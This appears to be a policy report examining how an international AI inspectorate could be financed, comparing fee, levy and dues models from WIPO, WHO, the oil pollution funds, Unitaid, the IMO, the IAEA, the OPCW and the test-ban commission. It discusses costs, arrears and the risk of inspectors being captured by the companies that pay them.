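WIPO does not need to pursue applicants who do not pay. According to the European Patent Office's page *What happens if I do not pay the fees due*, an applicant has one month to pay, then receives a reminder that gives her another month and may add a late fee. If she still hasn't paid, the office declares her application withdrawn, so she loses the service without accumulating debt.

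No single applicant can threaten WIPO's finances. Huawei, the largest in 2024, filed about 6,600 international applications that year, between 2% and 3% of the total. A general fall in demand is a bigger danger. WIPO's 2024/25 budget assumed 590,400 patent applications, and officials later cut the estimate to 550,200. For 2026/27 they used their chief economist's low forecast of fee income, which would be a sensible practice for any body funded by fees.

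An AI body could sell certificates in the same way, but WIPO's service is valuable because states have promised by treaty to recognise an international filing. A safety certificate that no government or customer required would be worth little to a developer, and developers with a lot to hide would be especially unlikely to buy one.

### Vaccine makers pay for access to viruses

Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent ones. WHO coordinates a network of laboratories that collects samples from patients and prepares viruses for manufacturers. In 2007 Indonesia withheld bird flu samples because it feared its people would be unable to afford the resulting vaccines. WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share viruses and companies provide benefits in return.

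As part of their contribution, companies that use the network are supposed to pay WHO a combined yearly sum equal to half of the network's running costs. WHO put those costs at about $56.5 million for 2010, so the companies' share was about $28 million. The industry worked out its own formula for dividing the bill, based mainly on each company's sales of influenza products. Although the bill is based on running costs, WHO spends most of the money helping countries prepare for a pandemic and keeps some for responding to one.

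WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework sets no fine for companies that don't pay. Companies that receive viruses with pandemic potential sign separate contracts with WHO, promising benefits such as a share of their vaccines. WHO can name a company that fails to contribute, but it could hardly stop a vaccine maker from getting virus samples during an outbreak, because that would harm patients.

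An AI body would have to find something that developers need as much as vaccine makers need viruses. It might collect confidential reports of accidents and attacks from many companies and share the lessons with those that paid. This would probably raise some money from smaller developers, but the largest companies see the most incidents on their own systems, so they would contribute more information than they received. As with states in arrears, the body could hardly withhold an urgent safety warning from a company that had not paid.

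### Oil companies pay through government reports

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, in London, pay victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance is not enough. Under the main fund's 1992 treaty, the insurance and the fund together can pay up to about $280 million for one spill. More than 120 states belong to that fund, but oil companies supply the money.

A company must contribute if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in one year. Governments report each year which companies passed this threshold and how much oil each received. The member states decide how much to raise, and the fund's secretariat splits the total among the companies in proportion to their tonnage and invoices them directly. For example, if members wanted £15 million and companies had received 1.5 billion tonnes, the charge would be a penny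 a tonne, and a refinery that received 10 million tonnes would owe £100,000. The fund needs little money in a year with few claims, but a major spill can require a separate and much larger charge.

A company that pays late owes interest, and the fund can sue it. Member states must make sure that companies in their territory pay, using penalties if necessary, but a government does not normally owe the money itself. The system is weakest when governments fail to report which companies should pay, because the fund cannot invoice companies it hasn't identified. Members have therefore agreed to delay compensation to a government's own authorities when that government's reports are badly overdue. The treaty also counts the oil of companies under common control together, so a large importer can't avoid paying by splitting into smaller companies.

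*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes an AI fund that resembles the international oil funds, though the idea came from schemes that protect the financial system. The AI industry would pay for at least part of it. The fund would compensate victims whose lawsuits were likely to fail, for example because nobody could have foreseen what the AI system did. This is insurance and would not pay for inspectors, but the oil funds' method of billing companies would work equally well for inspections. The United States never joined the oil funds and set up a national one instead, so it might also stay out of an AI version.

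### An airline ticket levy that only some states adopted

A levy can work without every country taking part. Brazil, Chile, France, Norway and the United Kingdom founded Unitaid in 2006 to make treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria cheaper and easier to obtain. France financed its share with a levy on air tickets, which ranged from €1 for an economy flight within Europe to €40 for a long-distance flight in business or first class. Airlines collected the levy with the fare and paid it to the French state, which passed money on to Unitaid.

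About ten countries introduced a similar levy, including Chile and South Korea. Britain and Brazil funded Unitaid from their ordinary budgets, and the United States did neither. The levy gave Unitaid a new source of money, but it still depended heavily on France, which became by far its largest contributor.

The levy was hard to avoid because it applied to flights leaving the country, so a passenger in Paris could not escape it by choosing an American airline. States without an AI industry could copy this by taxing AI services sold to their residents, wherever the developer was based. A 0.1% levy on $50 billion of sales would raise $50 million. As with dues based on developers' revenue, companies could lower the bill by bundling AI with other software.

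The French levy also shows that a government can find other uses for a successful tax. France sharply raised its ticket tax in March 2025, mainly to reduce its own budget deficit. A treaty could oblige states to pass on a fixed amount each year, but that payment would in effect be an assessed contribution.

### The shipping charge that states keep postponing

The IMO, the UN's shipping agency, has tried to go much further. In April 2025, one of its committees approved a charge on greenhouse gas emissions that shipowners would pay into an international fund. The charge would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85% of international shipping's emissions.

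Each ship would have two yearly limits on its emissions per unit of energy used. According to the law firm King & Spalding's note *IMO’s Net-Zero Framework and the Global Carbon Price on Shipping* (2025), the limits for 2028 would be 89.6 and 77.4 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule. The owner would pay $380 a tonne for emissions above the looser limit and $100 a tonne for those between the two.

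An ordinary ship emitting 93.3 grams per megajoule might use 400 million megajoules a year, or roughly 10,000 tonnes of fuel oil. It would owe $562,400 for the 1,480 tonnes it emitted above the looser limit and $488,000 for the 4,880 tonnes between the two limits, or about $1.05 million in total. A ship at the stricter limit of 77.4 grams would owe nothing, and a ship below it could also sell its surplus to another ship.

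States would enforce the IMO's charge on ships under their flags, and port authorities could check foreign ships. King & Spalding note that a state could object and opt out, but its ships might still have to comply to dock in other countries. The IMO denies that the charge is a tax, because the amount depends on a ship's performance and the money would go to a dedicated fund instead of national treasuries.

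The American government rejected the distinction. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework* puts the framework's expected revenue at $10–15 billion a year. Before the October 2025 vote on adopting it, two American cabinet secretaries threatened supporting states with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and individual officials with sanctions. In 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "while I'm president, there will be no global taxes".

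Adopting the charge required two-thirds of the treaty parties voting, but postponing the decision required only a simple majority. Saudi Arabia proposed a year's delay and won by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to S&P Global. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the plan, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). By November several delegations were arguing that the treaty annex could not contain mandatory payments, Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported.

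In December 2026 members approved a weaker outline as the basis for further talks, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). It leaves the new emission limits open and would let shipping companies invest in cleaner shipping projects, possibly earning a return, instead of paying the fund. The rules could start in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply by 2030. Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay as shipping rules could slip* (2026) reports that members must wait six months before adopting any substantial change to the text. The original plan is still formally available, but Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, thinks it is increasingly unlikely to be adopted unchanged.

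An AI levy of $100 million a year would be at most 1% of the shipping charge, so it would burden companies far less. That might soften objections about cost, though not Trump's objection to global taxes of any size. The levy would also have less support, because the shipping fund promised money to developing countries and rewards to owners of clean ships, while an AI levy that paid only for inspectors would offer most governments no such tangible benefit.

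AI developers may ask for a similar investment option, which would let them spend their levy on their own safety research instead. Some of that research might be excellent, but the inspectorate would be left without money and the companies would decide what to investigate.

### An audit fee for AI developers

Curl suggests that an AI body charge companies for audits. He calculates that charging roughly $200,000 to each of the about 45 companies that can afford to build their own large models would raise $9 million, which he rounds to $10 million. For comparison, he reports that publicly traded American companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on financial reporting.

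The fee would cover about 16% of the illustrative inspectorate's $57.4 million budget. Other organisations get a somewhat larger share of their funding from their own activities. Curl reports that the ITU expected 20.9% of its 2024 budget to come from charges such as filing fees and publication sales, and that the International Organization for Standardization earned nearly a third of its 2023 income from royalties on its standards.

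A fee of $200,000 would not cover the audit, because tests and visits in the illustrative budget cost $992,000 a year for each developer, before salaries. If 45 companies each paid $992,000, the body would collect $44.6 million, and each company would pay less than half of the Sarbanes-Oxley average. A flat fee of this size would be trivial for Google but could matter to a university spin-off, so the body might charge by the number and size of the models it tested.

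Curl's fee depends on member states passing laws that require the audits. The United States could require them for companies based there, and other countries could ban the sale of unaudited models to their residents. A developer would probably not leave the European market to save $1 million, but it might well leave a small country that acted alone, or delay its release there.

Companies could avoid some of the cost by describing a new model as an update of an old one, or by keeping it just below the size that requires an audit. A company that used its best model only internally might owe nothing, even though inspectors might most need to see that model. The law should therefore require payment when a company trains a model above a certain size, whether or not it sells access.

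### A charge on investment or chips

A very small levy on the industry's investment would raise more than the audit fee would. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. A 0.01% levy on that investment would raise $72.5 million, enough to pay for the illustrative inspectorate with $15 million left over. A company that invested $200 billion would owe $20 million.

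All four companies are American, so the simplest way to collect the money would be an act of Congress. Without one, countries could charge the companies for building data centres on their territory. If 30% of the investment took place in countries that joined, the charge would raise about $22 million.

Investment is an imprecise basis for charging AI companies. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so they would pay only if the data centres' owners passed the charge on. Companies could also try to avoid the charge by leasing equipment or putting it in a joint venture. At 0.01%, the charge on a $100 million building would be $10,000, which might be less than the legal fees for avoiding it, so few companies would bother, and those that opposed the charge would do better to lobby against it.

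A fee on chips would be closer to the oil funds' method. Each government would report every operator with more than, say, 10,000 advanced AI chips in its territory, and the oversight body would invoice those operators. At $10 a chip per year, 10 million chips would raise $100 million. An operator with 100,000 chips would owe $1 million a year, on hardware that cost about $3 billion if each chip cost $30,000. Operators would be unlikely to move a data centre abroad to avoid a fee that small, though governments might refuse to report chips used for secret work. Inspectors would also learn from the reports where the chips were, which could be more useful to them than the money.

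| Charge | Yearly yield | Who would have to legislate | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 audit fee, 45 companies | $9.0 million | States where developers are based or sell | Keep a model below the size limit |
| Audit fee at full testing cost, 45 companies | $44.6 million | The same states | The same, or call a new model an update |
| 0.1% of $50 billion in AI sales | $50.0 million | States where customers live | Attribute the price to other software |
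| 0.01% of four companies' investment | $72.5 million | The United States, or each state hosting data centres | Lease equipment or use a joint venture |
| $10 a chip, 10 million chips | $100.0 million | States hosting data centres | Put chips in a country outside the treaty |

The best-known ideas for charging AI companies in 2025 were not meant to fund international oversight. In May, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue from using AI models. He expected AI to eliminate many jobs, and suggested that governments redistribute the money. In August, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. Critics questioned whether that deal was legal.

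Both rates are far higher than those in the table. A government that controls exports can evidently get the largest companies in the industry to agree to pay for access. To fund international oversight, it would have to give some of that money to an international body that might inspect that government's companies, and no government had a strong reason to do so in 2025.

### When the inspected pay the inspector

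An inspector whose salary comes from AI companies may hesitate to upset them. Credit rating agencies are the standard example of this problem. Before 2008, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. An agency that was too strict could lose the business to a competitor. Many securities with the highest ratings later collapsed.

There is good experimental evidence that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which randomly chosen factories had to use a new system. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed rate from a central pool, and other staff repeated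 some of the measurements to check them. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether an AI model is dangerous. Still, an AI body could copy the whole system. Each developer would pay its $1 million into a shared account before the year began. Officials would draw the inspection team by lot from qualified staff who had not recently worked for that developer, and pay them the same whatever they found. A second team would repeat a tenth of the tests, adding about $40,000 per model at the computing costs assumed earlier.

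A developer that disliked the result of an inspection could not dismiss the inspectors or hire friendlier ones. It could refuse to pay the following year, but that would break national law, and the body would lose only one of 45 payments. Inspections should continue while a developer's fee is unpaid, as they should when a state falls behind on its dues.

The investment charge would be riskier in this respect. If four companies supplied the whole budget, each would provide a quarter on average, so a lawsuit by one of them could leave the body unable to pay its staff. It would help if governments collected the charge, because the companies would then owe the money to their own tax authorities. But a government could withhold the money to protect its companies.

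Developers should pay the fee when they submit a model, with no refund if it fails, because a body paid for each approval would lose money whenever it refused one. Even then, the body would benefit from a busy industry, which might lead it to treat developers as customers. WIPO's current budget, for example, includes extra spending on marketing and "customer relationship management", which is reasonable for an agency that sells a service but would look odd at an inspectorate. Critics have long accused WIPO of favouring patent owners because they supply its income, but this is difficult to prove because its member states also gave it the task of promoting intellectual property.

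The opposite problem is that a body could invent unnecessary tests to charge for them. Governments can control this by approving the total budget and setting fees to match. They already do this at WIPO, whose members approved the 2026/27 budget in July 2025, according to WIPO's *Results, Budget, Risk and Performance*. Companies could comment on the fees but should have no vote on them.

The formula also needs a firm legal basis. The European Commission charges the largest online platforms a yearly supervision fee, which depends on their number of users and is capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 an EU court ruled that the Commission had set out the calculation in the wrong kind of legal act. The court let the fee stand for up to a year while the Commission corrected the mistake. If a court cancelled an international body's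 fee immediately, the body could run out of money. The EU's profit-based cap would also be a poor model for an AI fee, because a platform that makes a loss pays nothing, and several leading AI developers have lost billions of dollars.

Even the best of these designs would leave companies some influence. An inspector earning $300,000 may hope for a job at a developer that pays several times as much, whether companies or governments fund her salary. Members could bar inspectors, for two years after they leave, from working for any company they had inspected, but members would then have to offer higher salaries to recruit them. In the illustrative budget, a 20% raise for the 100 technical staff and inspectors would cost $6 million a year, two-thirds of what Curl's audit fee would bring in.

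## How nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors are paid

Governments, not companies, pay almost the whole cost of the international bodies that check for nuclear and chemical weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work on chemical weapons. A third body monitors for nuclear explosions under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never taken effect. All three bill their members on a version of the UN scale, but the IAEA and the OPCW have also needed other money.

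### What the IAEA spends on inspections

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). About 39% of the operating part, or €171.4 million, pays for safeguards, the inspections and measurements that track nuclear material. Inspectors carry out almost 3,000 checks in the field each year, according to The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). Safeguards spending therefore averages about €57,000 per check, including laboratory work and headquarters staff.

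Members' dues do not cover all the verification work the IAEA has planned, so officials have to look for voluntary contributions for the rest.

| Verification costs in 2026 | In the regular budget | Unfunded |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out safeguards | €150.1 million | €33.5 million |
| Other verification | €3.2 million | €5.0 million |
| Management and shared services | €18.0 million | €1.6 million |
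| Capital investment | €1.0 million | €11.1 million |
| **Total** | **€172.4 million** | **€51.3 million** |

So 23% of the planned verification work depends on gifts, and over 90% of the capital investment does.

The IAEA has a policy against paying inspectors with voluntary donations, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA*, which describes a study by the US Congress's auditors. The policy stops a donor from threatening an inspector's job, but it also means the IAEA can hire more inspectors only if members raise the regular budget or take money from other work.

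Members have been reluctant to raise the IAEA's budget. They held the 2026 budget at its 2025 level, although under the IAEA's own formula, keeping up with prices required increases of 3.8% a year. If they do the same for 2027, the budget will buy about 7% less than it did in 2025. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards keeps growing. The EU (2026) agreed to support another frozen budget, but told the IAEA's budget committee that such budgets "will not be sustainable over time".

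### How the IAEA shields poorer members

For decades the IAEA has charged many poorer members less for safeguards than for its other work. A country with no reactors might reasonably object to paying for inspections of other countries' reactors. Seventy-four members qualified for this relief for 1982, according to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Members' Contributions for 1982* (1981).

Members have been phasing the relief out since 2006. The draft scale for 2026, in IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), works as follows:

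1. Officials split the bill into €172.4 million for safeguards and €266.6 million for everything else.
2. They give each member a base rate derived from its UN percentage. The largest payer's rate is 25%, instead of the UN's 22%, and the 21 smallest payers stay at 0.001%. Officials multiply all the other UN percentages by about 0.962 so that the total comes to 100%.
3. Every member pays its base rate for everything except safeguards.
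4. For safeguards, 122 members count as "shielded", but most of the shield has gone. Only one category, which had 25 years to adjust, still gets a discount and pays 88% of its base rate. Another 26 members, mostly newer ones, pay the full base rate.
5. The remaining 32 members pay whatever is left of the safeguards bill, in proportion to their base rates.

A country in the discounted category with a base rate of 0.1% would owe about €266,600 for general work and €151,700 for safeguards. Without the discount, it would owe €20,700 more. At the present pace, the discount will disappear in 2032.

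A similar shield would be a cheap way to win support for an AI inspectorate. If the 129 UN members with the smallest shares paid nothing towards a $100 million inspectorate, the American bill would only rise from $22 million to about $22.4 million. A shield that also covered large middle-income countries such as India and Brazil would cost more.

### Inspections in exchange for assistance

The IAEA also helps countries use nuclear technology, for instance to treat cancer or improve crops. It expects to have €129.1 million for this programme in 2026. Most of it, €92.1 million, should come from the Technical Cooperation Fund, to which members contribute voluntarily. Members agree on a target for the fund, and the IAEA asks each of them for a share.

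Many developing countries care more about technical cooperation than about inspections. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, wants the regular budget to reflect the "equal importance" of assistance, safety and safeguards (*Statement of the Group of 77 and China*, 2026). It also wants the target for the voluntary fund, €98 million for 2027, to change in line with the regular budget. The EU supports technical cooperation too, but stresses that safeguards are a legal obligation and will probably need more money.

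The IAEA's members need a two-thirds majority for financial decisions, so governments that want more inspectors and those that want more help with hospitals or farming cannot easily pass a budget without each other. The first group may therefore have to offer more help to get more inspectors. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT* describes this need for balance as one obstacle to a larger safeguards budget. Another is that governments hesitate to strengthen an organisation that might one day use its powers against them.

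The bargain has held the IAEA together, but it is lopsided: members must pay for inspections, while they can cut their voluntary contributions for assistance whenever they like. The G77 complains that assistance funding is still not "sufficient, assured and predictable". Developing countries would have good reason to demand firmer promises from the founders of an AI body.

### Monitoring the 2015 Iran deal

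In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA had to check that Iran kept its promises, but the agency's members had already set its budget, and most of them had no part in the deal. The IAEA estimated the extra cost at €9.2 million a year.

Voluntary contributions were already paying about €800,000 a month for monitoring under an interim agreement. In August 2015 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, warned members that this money would run out by the end of September. Governments gave more, and the IAEA's board approved the new work "subject to the availability of funds". Roughly half the cost later moved to the regular budget.

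Gifts made sense at first because they let inspectors start work without waiting for the next budget. But the deal's limits were meant to last ten years or more, and any donor could have stopped paying after one, so gifts were a poor source of long-term funding. Members could have avoided that risk cheaply by adding the whole cost, which was tiny compared with what was at stake, to the regular budget from 2016.

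However, secure funding would not have kept the inspections in Iran going. The inspectors left after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In November 2026 the IAEA still had no access to Iran's declared sites except the Bushehr power plant, according to the Turkish news report *UAEA Genel Direktörü Grossi, İran nükleer programında müzakerelere dönüş çağrısı yaptı*.

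### Late payment at the IAEA

In September 2023 the IAEA was short about €220 million, according to Bloomberg's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Risks Running Out of Money on US, China Standoff*. The United States owed €77 million and China €60 million. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the board that within a month he might be unable to pay salaries "or for the lights", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*.

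Bloomberg linked the shortage to the rivalry between the United States and China, which were arguing at the IAEA about Japan's release of water from the Fukushima plant and Australia's planned nuclear-powered submarines. The rivalry may explain some of China's delay in paying. But the United States usually paid late in the year, so its unpaid bill in September is weak evidence that it was applying pressure.

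Late payment caused the same problem again in November 2025, when the EU (2025) described a "serious liquidity situation." Grossi warned in 2026 that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not yet paid, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*. The IAEA was still operating in November, but its director general had again spent months asking for money.

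Officials have proposed, with EU support, raising the agency's reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. That would help if a payment arrived a few weeks late. It would not last long if the United States and China both withheld their dues, which together make up about 45% of each year's total, or roughly €200 million.

### The state with chemical weapons pays

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, a state that possesses chemical weapons must destroy them at its own expense. It must also pay the OPCW to verify their storage and destruction, unless the organisation's Executive Council decides otherwise. All members share the OPCW's other costs, including routine inspections of the chemical industry, on an adjusted UN scale.

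The rule is easy to defend. Russia and the United States had declared by far the largest stockpiles, and it would have been odd to charge countries that had never made nerve gas for monitoring its destruction. The charge also fell as the monitoring work decreased. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in 2023, so the OPCW no longer needed inspectors stationed at destruction plants.

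The OPCW had to pay its inspectors first and then bill the states they had visited. Governments disputed which costs they had to reimburse, and some paid late. By 2001, these delays and optimistic income forecasts had contributed to a cash crisis, and the OPCW cut back its inspections. Requiring a deposit before each year's inspections would have avoided much of this.

The rule also works only if the inspected state can pay. When Syria joined the convention in 2013, during its civil war, its government said it could not afford to destroy its weapons. The OPCW opened trust funds, and other governments gave about €50 million to the main one for destruction and lent ships and equipment. The exception was right, because insisting on payment could have left sarin in a war zone, but it spared Syria a cost that other possessors had to bear.

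A later trust fund paid for missions that investigated chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected to putting the team that identified the attackers into the regular budget. It voted against the budgets for 2019 and 2020 but lost both times. Because the regular budget then covered the team, Russia owed a share of its cost.

### The OPCW runs short

The cash shortage that led the OPCW to plan a pause in December 2026 was in ordinary dues, since the large declared stockpiles had already been destroyed. Members owed about €20 million by late November, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). The United States was not the only late payer, since other members owed almost a third of that even if it had paid nothing more since October.

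The pause came when the OPCW had important work to do in Syria. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors and the new Syrian authorities found large quantities of chemical weapons that his government had never declared. In *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Koblentz (2026) warned that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying such weapons.

Germany gave an extra €1.4 million and Spain an extra €350,000 in November, according to Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027.. اعرف السبب* (2026), an Egyptian news report. But both gifts were for trust funds covering work such as Syria missions and training, so the OPCW could not use them to cover the shortfall in its main budget. As a result, the OPCW can have money for a Syria mission but lack the staff and equipment to carry it out.

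The United States reportedly limited funding to two leading non-proliferation agencies, even though the State Department had described them as directly advancing American "national security, economic interests, and global stability" (Stricker, 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*). Founders of an AI body should not assume that a government will pay on time because it values the work.

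### Dues for a treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States and China, which signed but never ratified, and of Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

In November 1996, without waiting for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to enter into force, its signatories passed a resolution that set up a preparatory commission and made each of them liable for a share of the commission's costs. The shares follow the UN scale of assessments, adjusted for differences in membership. A signatory that has not paid in full within a year of receiving its bill, half the time the UN allows, loses its vote. Countries that never signed, such as India and Pakistan, owe nothing.

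The commission now has a budget of roughly $130 million a year. It has built more than 300 stations and laboratories to detect explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and it picked up all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the United States kept paying most of its share, presumably because it wanted the data.

This is good evidence that a body can collect compulsory dues for decades before ratification is complete, though not for everything. In 2001 the Bush administration decided to stop paying to prepare for on-site inspections, which would be possible only under a treaty it did not intend to ratify. The commission also has no right to send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

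Governments that signed an AI treaty could copy the resolution. A preparatory commission could spend its first years developing tests, hiring and training inspectors, and building a register of advanced chips. This early start would help because an inspectorate would struggle to recruit 100 specialists in the week its treaty took effect. However, the commission could visit a data centre only with the consent of the government concerned, and that limit might last for 30 years.

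### What proposals for an AI agency specify

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency would promote research, share the benefits of AI and monitor compliance with safety rules. The paper also proposes a separate agreement under which a country without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips, so the main reason to join would be access to chips.

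Belfield's agency would grow in stages, from joint evaluations by national institutes to trial inspections of data centres. National governments could pay for the early stages as they do now, so the agency would not need a large shared budget at first. It would need compulsory dues from its members by the time inspectors began to work for all of them.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023. It discusses risk thresholds, rules, kinds of agreement and five related processes, such as building scientific consensus and giving states incentives to join, none of which is funding. It recommends a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could halt the development of a dangerous model. If each government paid for its own institute, the shared cost would be small, but a government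 could weaken the audits by cutting its institute's budget.

Curl suggested an audit fee, and Bollinger and colleagues would limit each funder's share. Neither sets out complete funding rules for an inspectorate, which would include a scale of contributions, a penalty for arrears and a reserve.

A proposal for AI oversight can determine how large a budget the agency needs, even if it never mentions one. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would regulate any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, with thresholds ranging from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A single modern AI chip could perform 10<sup>21</sup> operations in about a month, so the lowest threshold would apply to many university laboratories and hobbyists. Reaching the highest in a month would take about 10,000 chips. An agency that had to watch everyone above the lowest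 threshold would need far more staff than one that watched a few large companies.

### Who would be inspected

The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's dues, and the agency's inspectors spend most of their time in other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept inspections, though the United States has volunteered some of its sites. American taxpayers are therefore paying mainly for information about other countries, whereas with an AI inspectorate they would be paying for inspections of their own country's industry.

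It might still agree if the inspectors also went to China. But this is probably the biggest weakness of the comparison with the IAEA, and a better formula for dues would not remove it.

The exchange of inspections for assistance would also work differently for AI. Many countries that accept nuclear inspections also want help with nuclear technology. Belfield expects AI oversight to concentrate on five to ten of the biggest companies, and the countries that host them need no help with AI. Assistance could persuade other members to vote for a budget and pay small dues, but it would not persuade the host countries to open their data centres. Withholding chips might have more effect on some host countries, though an import ban would put little pressure on the United States, which designs most of the advanced chips.

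### Charging the host state for private developers

Under the chemical weapons rule, governments paid for the verification of weapons they owned. AI developers are mostly private companies, so a host state would be paying for inspections of property it doesn't own. The state could recover the money from the companies under national law, and the inspectors would not bill the companies directly.

The rule need not apply to the whole budget. In the illustrative inspectorate of 150 staff, salaries and secure facilities cost $47.5 million a year, while tests and visits cost $992,000 for each of ten developers. Members could share the cost of salaries and facilities on the UN scale and charge the host states for tests and visits. The table assumes that seven of the developers are American, two are Chinese and one is based elsewhere.

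| Payer | Everything on the UN scale | Host states pay for tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $12.6 million | $17.4 million |
| China | $11.5 million | $11.5 million |
| All other members | $33.3 million | $28.5 million |

The United States would pay about 30% of the total, compared with the 70% it would owe if the whole bill were divided by computing power. If it refused to pay for the tests and visits, the inspectorate would lose $6.9 million but could still pay its staff from the other dues. The OPCW's experience suggests that the treaty should list exactly which costs the host must cover and require payment in advance.

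### Tools that change quickly

The IAEA can plan its work two years ahead because the physics of uranium does not change. AI inspectors would have less notice, since some of the proposals Scholefield and colleagues review would revise the computing threshold at least once a year, and two researchers they cite suggest doing so "every couple of months". If a revision doubled the number of models to inspect, an agency with a fixed two-year budget would have to test each one half as thoroughly or leave some out. Members could let the budget rise automatically with the number of models, up to a limit agreed in advance.

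AI tests are also less settled than nuclear measurements. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's 2024 view that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. An AI inspectorate would have to keep paying for research into better tests, a cost the illustrative budget leaves out.

Computing would make the budget even less predictable. Salaries and benefits make up 74% of the IAEA's operating budget for 2026, while equipment and intangible assets such as software make up only 4%. In the illustrative AI budget, computing takes 14%, and it would take more than 60% if evaluators let agents work ten times as long. The IAEA pays its inspectors from members' dues and relies on donations for most of its large equipment. Members of an AI body might be tempted to do the same, but evaluators cannot run the models they are testing without computing power, whereas nuclear inspectors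 can still count fuel rods while their agency waits for a new laboratory.
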